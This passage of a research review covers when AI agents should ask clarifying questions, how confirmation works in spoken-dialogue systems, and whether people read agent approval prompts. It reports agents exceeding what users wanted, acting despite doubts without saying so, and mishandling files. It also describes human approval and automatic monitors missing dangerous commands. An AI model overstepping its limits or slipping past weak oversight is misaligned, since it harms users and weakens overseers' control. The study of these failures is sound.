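Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number. Unanswerable ones were often about how the software worked internally. CLARITI asked about errors more often than GPT-5 did, because error information had the strongest link to success in an earlier analysis.

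Only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and CLARITI had an answer in the full report. This lowers how confident an agent needs to be to act without asking. If a question has a probability q of settling the matter and otherwise adds no information, the agent should act when p > 1 − c/(q(1 + L)), where p is the probability that its assumption is right, c is the penalty for asking and L is the penalty for a mistake. With q = 0.37 and c = 0.1, the threshold falls from 99% to about 97% when L = 9, and from 95% to about 86% when L = 1. Unanswerable questions are therefore a stronger reason to assume when mistakes are minor than when they are serious.

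Even this may overstate the value of questions, because a useless exchange can do harm. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a version of CLARITI without rewarding answerability, the agent repaired only 24.4% of faults, barely more than with no questions. On the other hand, real users may know things they left out of the full report. The study measured burden only by counting questions, and no real person answered them.

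A form can waste its users' time in the same way. It asks everyone about a return journey, including people who are moving house.

### How training teaches an agent to ask

Developers can train a model to ask better questions with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Questions are difficult to score, though, because raters may prefer polite, fluent ones that contribute nothing to the task.

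Deng and colleagues score a question by the information it brings. The simulated user's goal is known during training, so the reward is how much the probability the model assigns to that goal rises from before the question to after the answer. Not asking earns zero, and a question that only adds confusing text earns less than zero. The simulated user also has to limit what it reveals. If it revealed everything in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the model would learn to ask only that.

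After training on customer-service tasks for a shop, a small model asked questions on behalf of five agents in shop and airline tasks. Their average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without the training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%. The gains were modest partly because the agents were weak. One succeeded in only 18% of tasks even when it knew everything the user wanted, so questions couldn't have helped it much.

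An answer may also tell the agent something about the user without affecting what the agent should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't help the agent choose, but asking when they need to arrive could settle it.

CLEAT scores a question by how much asking it changes the agent's success rate. It continues a conversation from a given point several times, making the agent ask the question in some runs and letting it proceed normally in others. Suppose the agent books a suitable flight in six out of ten runs when it proceeds normally, and in nine out of ten when it first asks about the arrival time. That question scores 0.3, the difference between the two success rates. If asking about the airline also leads to six successes in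 ten, that question scores 0.

These comparisons train a small controller to predict the value of each possible question, and train the agent to make better use of the answers. In the finished system, the controller makes the agent ask a question only when that question's predicted value is above zero. Otherwise the agent carries on, and may still ask questions of its own. This test is much like Horvitz's rule, except that the system learns the values from experience. The values also have to be updated during training, because an agent that gets better at guessing has less need to ask. When the researchers stopped updating the controller, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

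Using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of its tests. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative, and 84.0% on judging whether a request was underspecified, compared with 77.5%. Other gains were slight, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecoms support, a difference well within the variation between runs. The agent itself had also learned, since it scored 59.5% on travel planning without the controller choosing its questions.

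But the trained agent still often missed necessary details. In one test of requests with missing information, it obtained every necessary detail in only 34.9% of cases, although it gave the right final answer in 48.4%. It must therefore have reached some of those answers through lucky or reasonable assumptions. All the users were simulated, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to live conversations because it needs to replay the same conversation several times.

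### Silent and stated assumptions

An agent that decides not to ask can still tell the user what it has assumed, so that the user can correct it. For example, an agent booking travel could reply "Booked for this Friday, assuming you didn't mean next week" instead of just "Booked". For this reason, Wen and colleagues counted stated assumptions separately from answers that showed no awareness that information was missing.

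Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if each claim it relies on meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it by answering a question, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. An agent that cancels a non-refundable reservation and then mentions the second Sophia Silva has stated its assumption too late. This standard is stricter than Horvitz's rule, which would let an agent act silently if it was confident enough.

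The worked thresholds show that stating an assumption could help, but most of the benefit depends on the user reading the message. Suppose a wrong ticket carries a penalty of 9 if nobody notices, but only 1 if the user sees the assumption in time and cancels. If users always noticed, the threshold for acting without asking would fall from 99% to 95%. If they noticed half the time, the average penalty for a mistake would be 5, and the threshold would be about 98.3%.

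Agents don't reliably tell the user about a doubt when they act despite it. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo their actions, and those that had been holding back became more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 acted after seeing a count of two matching records, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The researchers did not test the newest models this way.

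Users can also state their assumptions. In another set of tasks, a user asked an agent to delete a folder that wasn't empty or close an account that was still in use. When the user left the mistaken assumption unstated, earlier agents went ahead in 67% of runs, even though a count showed the problem. When the user added a claim such as "It is empty", they went ahead in only 28%, apparently because they now had something to check. But wrongly saying that only one reservation matched had the opposite effect, raising the rate at which agents canceled it from 65% to 78%.

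## Does repeating a request back to the user catch misunderstandings?

An agent that states its assumptions relies on the user to notice a wrong one. Telephone systems that take spoken requests have worked this way for decades. They misheard callers so often that designers had them repeat details back, and researchers recorded what callers did when the details were wrong. Speech recognition has since improved, so the old error rates are mainly of historical interest, but people's reactions to a wrong confirmation have probably changed less.

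Skantze, in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, distinguishes two ways a listener can fail. In a non-understanding, the listener gets no interpretation of what the speaker said, or gets several and can't choose between them. In a misunderstanding, the listener gets a wrong interpretation and believes it. A system can respond to a non-understanding at once by asking the caller to repeat. It has no reason to ask after a misunderstanding, so the caller has to catch it. Forms have both problems too. A form may reject an impossible date such as 31 June but accept an order for the wrong drug.

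*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) includes part of a call to a Dutch train information service. The caller asked to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller gave the right destination again, but the system's next question was about travelling to Utrecht.

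### Why misunderstandings do more damage

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) had 46 people telephone RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms at their university. Each person attempted up to ten assigned bookings, for a total of 449 calls and 8,278 turns. The system failed to understand 17.0% of turns and misunderstood another 13.5%. Native speakers of English completed 85.2% of their bookings, while other participants completed 44.1%.

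Bohus and Rudnicky then fitted an equation that predicts whether a call succeeds from how often each kind of error occurs in it. Misunderstandings had 2.24 times the weight of non-understandings. The equation gives a call with no errors a 99.5% chance of success. That chance falls to 95.5% if the system fails to understand 30% of turns, and to 57% if it misunderstands 30% of them. These figures describe a correlation, and a call on a bad line may go wrong for several reasons at once.

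Errors also add up over a request, just as wrong defaults do. A system that hears each of five details correctly 90% of the time gets all five right in only 59% of requests if the errors are independent. They probably aren't independent, because a noisy line or an unfamiliar accent affects every detail. The share of requests that are entirely right could range from 50%, if no two errors ever occurred in the same request, to 90%, if the errors always occurred together.

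### When to confirm and how

A speech recogniser usually gives each result a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the result is to match what the user said. Choularton and Dale (2004), in *User Responses to Speech Recognition Errors*, explain that commercial systems accepted results that scored above an upper threshold, rejected those below a lower threshold and asked again, and asked the user to confirm those in between. Krahmer and colleagues note that some systems also used the score to choose between explicit and implicit confirmation.

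Explicit confirmation takes an extra exchange, even when the system heard correctly. Implicit confirmation is quicker because the system asks its next question in the same turn, but it is easier to miss. RoomLine's users corrected 250 of 279 wrong explicit confirmations (about 90%), but immediately corrected only 111 of 229 wrong implicit ones (48%).

These rates make a large difference to a request with five details. Suppose again that the system recognizes each detail correctly 90% of the time. If users catch 90% of the errors, and the system processes every correction correctly, each detail ends up right 99% of the time and the whole request 95% of the time. If they catch half the errors, the whole request is right 77% of the time.

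The best choice depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it does. Suppose answering a yes-or-no question costs the user 1 in time and patience, listening to an implicit confirmation costs 0.2, and a mistake that nobody catches costs 20. Users catch 90% of mistakes with explicit confirmation and 50% with implicit confirmation. If q is the chance that the system has misheard, and we ignore the effort of making corrections, the average costs are:

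| Confirmation | Average cost |
|---|---|
| None | 20q |
| Implicit | 0.2 + 10q |
| Explicit | 1 + 2q |

Skipping confirmation has the lowest expected penalty when the system is more than 98% sure, implicit confirmation does between 90% and 98%, and explicit confirmation does below 90%. If the penalty for an uncaught mistake is 200, the 98% threshold rises to 99.8% and the 90% threshold to 99%. So, as in Horvitz's rule, a system should check a payment far more readily than the subject of a reminder.

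*Implicitly-supervised learning in spoken language interfaces* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2007) reports how often two real systems asked users for explicit confirmation. RoomLine, which used a threshold, asked after 17.6% of users' utterances. Let's Go! Public, which gave bus times to callers in Pittsburgh, confirmed every piece of information and asked after 43.0% of utterances.

Rejecting doubtful results also makes users repeat themselves unnecessarily. In the half of the 2005 experiment that ran without human help, RoomLine rejected about 7% of turns because of low confidence scores, but it had interpreted about 40% of those rejected turns correctly.

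Choularton and Dale studied 2,486 calls to a pizza-ordering service that a company was testing with real customers. The software misrecognised 19.6% of what they said, counting any difference from a human transcript, however trivial. These errors didn't necessarily lead to wrong pizzas, because the system read orders back. When one customer asked for a large ham and pineapple pizza, the system replied, "ok a large house supreme but no black olives," and the customer said, "incorrect." Reading the order back worked well here because customers know which pizza they want and can recognise its name.

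### How people respond to a wrong confirmation

Krahmer and colleagues had 20 people make 120 calls to two Dutch train information systems. One system mostly used implicit confirmation, while the other used only explicit confirmation. The researchers examined 443 confirmation questions and the callers' replies. In 145 cases, the system had misheard something or made a wrong assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel that day.

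| Reply | Explicit, right | Explicit, wrong | Implicit, right | Implicit, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Contained "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Corrected a detail | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Silence | 0% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |

Callers rarely said "no" to a wrong implicit confirmation, because the system had asked them something else. If it asks what time they want to leave for Utrecht, and they aren't going to Utrecht, they have to reject the destination and may also have to give the time. Some callers fell silent. One asked to travel on the first day of Christmas, and the system replied, "What time do you want to travel on July 12?" The caller said nothing, so the system apologised for not understanding and asked about 12 July again.

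Even after an explicit yes-or-no question, only 56.6% of the replies to a wrong confirmation contained a "no". Another 6.1% contained a "yes", as when a caller confirms the city but corrects the station. A system that checks only for "no" will therefore miss many corrections. A program trained on several features of the replies correctly judged whether the confirmation was wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 68.2% for always guessing that it was right. But people had labelled those features by hand, so a working system would have done worse.

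Krahmer and colleagues left out 44 replies that were hard to interpret, including those where the caller had accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. The 92.3% in the table is therefore not the share of errors that callers caught.

RoomLine's figures include such cases and suggest that people often let an error pass because it doesn't matter. Users didn't immediately correct 118 wrong implicit confirmations. They corrected 49 of these later, nearly always because the error would have spoiled the booking. Of the 69 they never corrected, only 14 affected whether the user got the right room. If the system wrongly noted that someone wanted a whiteboard, for example, the room it found might still be suitable.

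That is reassuring for bookings, but it depends on users knowing which details matter.

People in laboratory studies also have less reason to object to errors than real customers. Choularton and Dale point out that someone who really wants to fly to Boston won't accept a ticket to Austin, whereas a participant in an experiment might accept it just to finish the task. They also describe a 1993 study by Stifelman of 103 recognition errors in an air travel system. In 35% of them, the user missed the error or the conversation failed.

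Catching an error doesn't always fix it, because the system can mishear the correction too. Bohus and Rudnicky (2007) compared users' answers to explicit confirmations, as the software recognised them, with whether it had understood the earlier request. When the software recognised a simple yes or no, that answer was right 89.9% of the time for RoomLine and 82.5% for the Pittsburgh bus service. The wrong answers include misheard ones as well as any user mistakes, so these figures don't measure users' attention alone.

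### Which confirmations people prefer

Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, compared explicit and implicit confirmation with a single confirmation at the end. Users preferred the final confirmation when the system made no errors, since it took fewer exchanges. They preferred explicit confirmation when an error occurred. This makes sense because a user who learns at the end that the second of five details was wrong may have to redo the others.

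But users can't know in advance whether an error will occur. Krahmer and colleagues suggest starting with implicit confirmation, switching to explicit confirmation when the user's replies suggest a problem, and switching back once the conversation is going well. This would keep most calls short, but it depends on the user reacting to the first error.

*Towards Personalization of Spoken Dialogue System Communication Strategies* (Gordon, Georgila and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with a simulated home assistant. Eighteen people typed requests, such as to turn on an air conditioner, and a hidden person operated the assistant. Some versions of the assistant stated what they had done, while others said only something like "Roger that." Some versions also made deliberate errors and then corrected them.

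People gave the highest ratings for overall quality, an average of 6.17 out of 7, to versions that made errors and stated what they had done. Versions that stated what they had done but made no errors averaged about 4.6. The researchers had not expected people to prefer a system that made mistakes, and the finding needs repeating because the study had so few participants. The ratings also don't show whether explicit confirmation helped people catch errors, because the screen already displayed the state of every device. "Roger that" is also less informative than the implicit confirmations in the train study because it mentions no details.

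### What to do after a non-understanding

A system that knows it hasn't understood can choose how to recover. In the Bohus and Rudnicky experiment from 2005, RoomLine chose at random among ten responses for half the participants. The researchers counted how often it understood the next thing the user said. Five of the responses were:

| Response | Next turn understood |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
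| Explain the situation and what the user can say | 58.5% |
| Repeat the question | 49.2% |
| Ask the user to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Ask the user to repeat | 33.7% |

Asking users to repeat themselves, perhaps the most obvious response, was one of the worst. Moving on did best, although its lead over giving help was not statistically significant. For example, when RoomLine couldn't work out whether someone wanted a small or a large room, it would stop asking and offer a particular room. Users could judge that room without having to describe what they wanted, much as when LookOut showed its user a week of the calendar. However, a system can understand the next reply without recovering the missing detail. If it moves on from a question about price, it could understand everything afterwards and still book a room that is too expensive.

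Skantze studied how people handle the same problem. In 40 conversations, eight operators guided eight users around a simulated campus. The operators couldn't hear the users, so they read the output of a speech recogniser, which showed less certain words in paler grey. Its word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the number of words spoken) was about 42%. Even so, the pairs finished 80% of the tasks within ten minutes, and very few of the users' remarks led to misunderstandings.

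When operators couldn't understand a remark, they said so only about a third of the time. Otherwise they continued giving directions or asked a question about the user's surroundings, such as "Do you see a wooden house in front of you?" They understood more of the user's next remark only after asking about the surroundings. The more often users heard "please repeat", the worse they felt they had done, while the number of remarks the operator didn't understand made no difference by itself.

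The question about the wooden house tests the operator's idea of where the user is, so it would reveal a mistake even if the operator had heard every word correctly but pictured the wrong street. This kind of question needs a fact that the user can check. Someone booking a train might be able to say whether they need to arrive before lunch, but they have no landmark to look for.

### What has improved

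RoomLine had a word error rate of 25.6% and a vocabulary of about a thousand words. It could handle "cancel reservation" but not "erase reservation", because its designers hadn't included that phrase. A current language model can handle such rewording, so this source of non-understandings has largely disappeared.

Recognition has improved too. In *$S^3$-Bench* (2026), a test of spoken science questions, the best model had a word error rate of 8.42%. This isn't directly comparable with RoomLine's rate, because RoomLine's callers spoke spontaneously over telephone lines. Even at the lower rate, if each of five details had an independent 8.42% chance of being wrong, all five would be right only 64% of the time.

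The remaining errors also tend to affect the words that matter most in a request. Technical terms and abbreviations still caused serious failures in the science test. *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech* (2025), which tested recognition of regional broadcasts, reports that its best system's remaining errors often involved uncommon names. A system that mishears only the name in "Book a table for two at Nguyen's" can call the wrong restaurant.

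Other errors are hard to spot because the result looks normal. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, counts "near-misses", in which the wrong word differs from the right one by only one or two letters. "Sunday" for "Monday" would qualify. It also has a category for text the software invents when nobody has spoken. An agent could mistake such text for a request and act on it, and reading the request back would catch the error only if someone was there to hear it.

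*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026), which describes an advice service for farmers, likewise reports that real words that sound alike remain a problem even in clean recordings, because only the rest of the sentence shows which word the farmer meant. In a small pilot using very noisy recordings, a judge did not prefer the advice based on improved transcripts, because both versions contained errors, though different ones.

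A voice agent may miss the user's reply to a confirmation question. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents, including many that chain together separate programs for recognition, language and speech. These often failed to respond when the caller said something very short or spelled something out. People usually answer a confirmation question with one word, and they often correct a name by spelling it.

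The agents also mispronounced or altered names and codes when speaking. As *EVA-Bench* notes, a caller who hears the wrong confirmation code can't tell from context that it is wrong, because they have never seen the right one. Reading details back can therefore check only what the user already knows, such as a traveller's destination.

A screen helps with some of these problems, since the user can reread a name or code, but it also makes speaking less convenient. One participant in *StepWrite* (2025), a study of writing by voice, complained about dictation: "I had to stare at the screen to confirm what it wrote."

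### Hearing every word and still getting it wrong

Even perfect speech recognition would not prevent every misunderstanding. In *Examining the Effects of Rephrasing User Input*, Tsourakis, Lisowska and colleagues give the example "When is the meeting next Friday?" On Monday 7 December 2026, "next Friday" could mean the 11th or the 18th.

Suppose a user says "next Friday", meaning the 18th, and the system takes it to mean the 11th. If the system asks, "Did you say next Friday?", the user will truthfully say yes, because those were the words, and each side will still have a different date in mind. This can also happen in a typed conversation, where nobody can mishear anything.

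Clark and Brennan's telephone callers could check a number by repeating it because a telephone number has only one reading. Repeating "next Friday" does not confirm the date, since two people can use the phrase to mean different Fridays.

A system that uses confidence scores to decide what to confirm can miss misunderstandings, because the scores estimate only whether the software has the right words. A clearly spoken "next Friday" gets a high score, so a system that confirms only low-scoring results won't check which date the user means. To decide whether to check, it would need a separate estimate of how likely it is to have the right meaning, but the language models that Su and Cardie tested often classified clear questions as ambiguous.

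A better confirmation states the interpretation in terms that can be read only one way, such as "Friday 18 December". Tsourakis and colleagues tested this with two versions of a spoken calendar. Seven people who spoke fluent English as a second language each worked through 30 scenarios with both versions. One version showed the words it had recognised, and the other showed its interpretation. If a user asked about meetings on Friday morning, the second version showed a question about meetings "between 06:00 and 12:00 on Fri Mar 19 2010". The user then pressed "Yes" or "No".

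This reveals two assumptions, the date and the hours that count as morning. Someone with a breakfast meeting at half past five could see that the system would miss it.

Users took longer to check the interpretations than the recognised words, averaging 5.8 seconds compared with 4.3 in the first session, and 4.8 compared with 3.6 in the second. But they needed fewer attempts per scenario, 2.5 instead of 3, partly because the interpretations hid unimportant recognition errors. If the software misrecognised a minor word but still got the meaning right, users didn't see the mistake and had no reason to reject the result.

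The study doesn't show how many ambiguous requests the interpretations caught, because the researchers didn't count those separately. Users also made mistakes in almost one in ten confirmations, even though the tasks were simple. They rejected correct results more often than they accepted wrong ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to carelessness, the small screen or the way the system worded its output.

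Repeating a request back can catch misunderstandings only about the details it includes. "A ticket to Leeds on Friday 18 December" lets the user check the date but not the fare type. Including every detail would make a spoken confirmation long and hard to remember, and a user who doesn't know what "off-peak" means couldn't check that part anyway. Approval prompts in text-based agents can also leave out details if they repeat the request instead of showing the action. Whether a spoken "yes" covers details the system never mentioned is partly a question about consent.

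A form with a calendar avoids the ambiguity of "next Friday" because the user picks an exact date, though they can still click on the 11th by mistake. Many booking forms show a summary before payment. This is the kind of final confirmation that Sagawa's users liked when there were no errors, but it catches mistakes only if people read it.

Showing both the weekday and the date gives an attentive reader another chance to notice an error, since the two should agree. But a mismatch is easy to overlook. An example interpretation in a paper by Tsourakis and colleagues refers to "Sun Mar 15 2010", which was a Monday.

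## Do people read what they are asked to approve?

A booking form won't let a traveller continue without entering a date, so they have to think of one, even if it's the wrong one. If an agent chooses the date and asks "Buy this ticket for £42?", the traveller can press "Yes" without reading anything. When the agent has got every detail right, the traveller gets the same ticket whether or not they checked, so nobody finds out if they didn't.

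Asking for approval also gives the agent less information than asking the user to choose. A user who picks one of five equally likely trains provides 2.3 bits of information. A user who approves 97% of proposals provides about 0.19 bits per answer on average, however many details each proposal contains. That can still be enough to prevent harm if the few proposals the user refuses are the ones that should be refused.

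Users also only have to approve the preset values on a form. But a form usually leaves at least a few fields blank, whereas an agent may fill in all five details of a ticket and ask the user a single yes-or-no question.

### Licences and app permissions

Researchers were studying careless approval long before agents could make bookings. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in 12 versions that differed in wording and presentation. People were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the buttons suggested that they had a free choice, although research in social psychology had suggested that polite requests would win more agreement. The more the dialog resembled a software licence, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell argue that licences had accustomed people to clicking "accept" on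 anything that looked like one.

Sauro reports in *Do Users Read License Agreements?* that more than half of these users answered in under eight seconds, too little time to read the notice. Sauro also examined logs from about 2,500 people installing consumer software, who spent a median of six seconds on the licence page. But Sauro points out that people can't negotiate a licence, and that refusing it means doing without software they have often already paid for. Ignoring a text that offers no real choice is fairly sensible, so these figures may exaggerate how carelessly people treat a question whose answer matters to them.

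App permissions gave people slightly more choice. In 2011, Android phones listed what an app could access, such as contacts or location, just before the user installed it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed others installing an app on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed.

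Three of the ten people who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped. One had worried about apps that asked for her location, but stopped worrying because so many did. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning at the time, so people had many chances to get used to them.

Reading the list wouldn't have helped everyone. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The permission that let an app make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it allowed charges to their credit card as thought it allowed calls. The scoring was strict, though, and about half of all answers were at least partly right.

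### When people do heed a warning

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found much more careful behaviour. The study recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings during normal use of Firefox and Chrome. Malware warnings concern sites that may install harmful software, and phishing warnings concern sites that try to trick people, for example into giving away a password. An SSL warning means that the browser can't confirm it has a secure connection to the right site. The table shows how often people continued past each type of warning.

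| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while SSL warnings often appeared because a harmless site had been set up badly.

There were still signs of fatigue. People clicked through Chrome's most common SSL error 81.8% of the time and through a rarer one, an expired certificate, 57.4% of the time. They also clicked through the common error faster. Across all of Chrome's SSL warnings, 47% of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds.

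But Akhawe and Felt mostly couldn't follow individuals over time, and a quick click may come from someone who recognises a false alarm on a familiar site. In their example, a person turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. Firefox remembered an exception by default, so this person would see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. Chrome showed a warning on every visit, so the same person would see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90%.

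Better design can make people much more likely to heed a warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote Chrome's SSL warning in short, plain sentences. They made the button for returning to safety bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". After Chrome adopted the new design, people heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%. The researchers had also hoped to improve understanding of the danger, but in 7,537 survey responses, comprehension remained low for every text they tested. The new design worked mostly by making the safe choice obvious.

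Designers of agents can't copy this directly. A browser can safely steer everyone away from a site that is almost certainly malicious. But most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so a prompt that steered everyone towards "Deny" would mainly stop useful work. The software could emphasise the right button only if it could identify which actions were dangerous.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

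Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, put the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which may reflect a change in the users or the prompts they saw rather than a loss of attention.

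Either figure proves little by itself, because most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. A careful user refuses nine of these, plus 20 harmless ones for other reasons, and so approves 97.1%. A careless user refuses only one harmful action and 20 harmless ones, and approves 97.9%. The careful user has stopped nine times as many harmful actions, yet their approval rates differ by less than a percentage point.

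Many people also switch off some of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. An approval rate doesn't count the actions that these choices let through without a prompt.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, since a plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and plans appear less often than approval prompts for individual commands. But people may also reject a plan because they want something added or changed, so the 39% doesn't show how often they would catch a dangerous plan.

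### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by having 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in an environment created for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

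Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, although testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed in other ways from those who saw only a few.

About 83% of testers missed the command even near the start of the session, so habituation during the session can't be the main reason for the low score. They may have arrived with the habit of approving everything, or failed to understand what they read. They also had no files of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said that the setting had influenced them to click through. People protecting their own work might do better than 13.6%, but the prompts would be reliable only if they did several times better.

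Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate model checks actions and blocks those it considers risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed, and 110 got past both.

Anthropic used these results to justify asking people less often. From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and small-team plans ran in auto mode unless the user chose otherwise, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. This interest doesn't make the test wrong, but the test compares auto mode with people who mostly weren't reading what they were asked to approve.

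In its March account, Anthropic is more cautious about replacing a careful reader. Its automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who do examine every action. In the August announcement, it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

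Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### Prompts that a careful reader can't judge

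Some approval prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, mostly from pages where programmers report bugs. In 158, the harm had already happened. The others described attacks that someone had demonstrated, or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, people had let the agent act without asking, often by turning on what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. The model contributed to 168 reports and the software around it to 218, both more than users did.

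In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a line of code that would check whether the file existed, print an error if it didn't, make the replacement and search for the result. The code was harmless, but the user needed to understand all of it to know that. One option was to approve the command and never be asked about that kind of edit again.

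A short prompt can be worse. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions setup.py contains, and the prompt doesn't show them. Even an expert who reads every word can't tell what they are approving without opening the file. Forms mostly avoid this problem because their designers decide in advance what each button does and can label it. An agent may write a new command for each step, so nobody has had the chance to label it.

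The 105 reports don't show how often review fails, because someone who reads a prompt and refuses to let an agent delete their photographs usually has no accident to report. Zhong and colleagues say users choose automatic approval because answering hundreds of prompts in a session is a burden, but some users may have wanted an unattended agent from the beginning.

### What programmers say they do

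*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

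Many also said they save their attention for risky requests. About 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This strategy would let people approve many harmless searches without much thought and still stop a deletion, but only if they notice the danger while skimming. They may overestimate how reliably they do that, since Anthropic's testers mostly approved a clearly dangerous command.

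The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than admit it. The interviews help explain why people become careless. One person said that checking everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described reviewing almost nothing when work was due in three hours.

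Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A traveller who has chosen standard class on 95% of trips has given an agent good evidence about the next one. If the traveller only clicked "Yes" each time an agent proposed it, they may never have considered the alternative. An agent that learns from those clicks could become more confident in its original guess.

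### Deciding in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people control an agent better when they write its rules themselves. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions: 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them.

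One group approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so many of them must have been reading the prompts. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the prompts described each action in plain language. They also saw only 18 prompts and had reason to refuse more than a third of them, whereas someone who sees one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones has much less reason to stay alert.

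Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. When prompted, they approved more of the unrequested actions than the people who had judged each action individually.

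| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 66.8% |

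The comparison is slightly unfair, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts, and they may have been the most cautious. But even with the automatic decisions included, about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules, against 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. After statistical adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of these actions.

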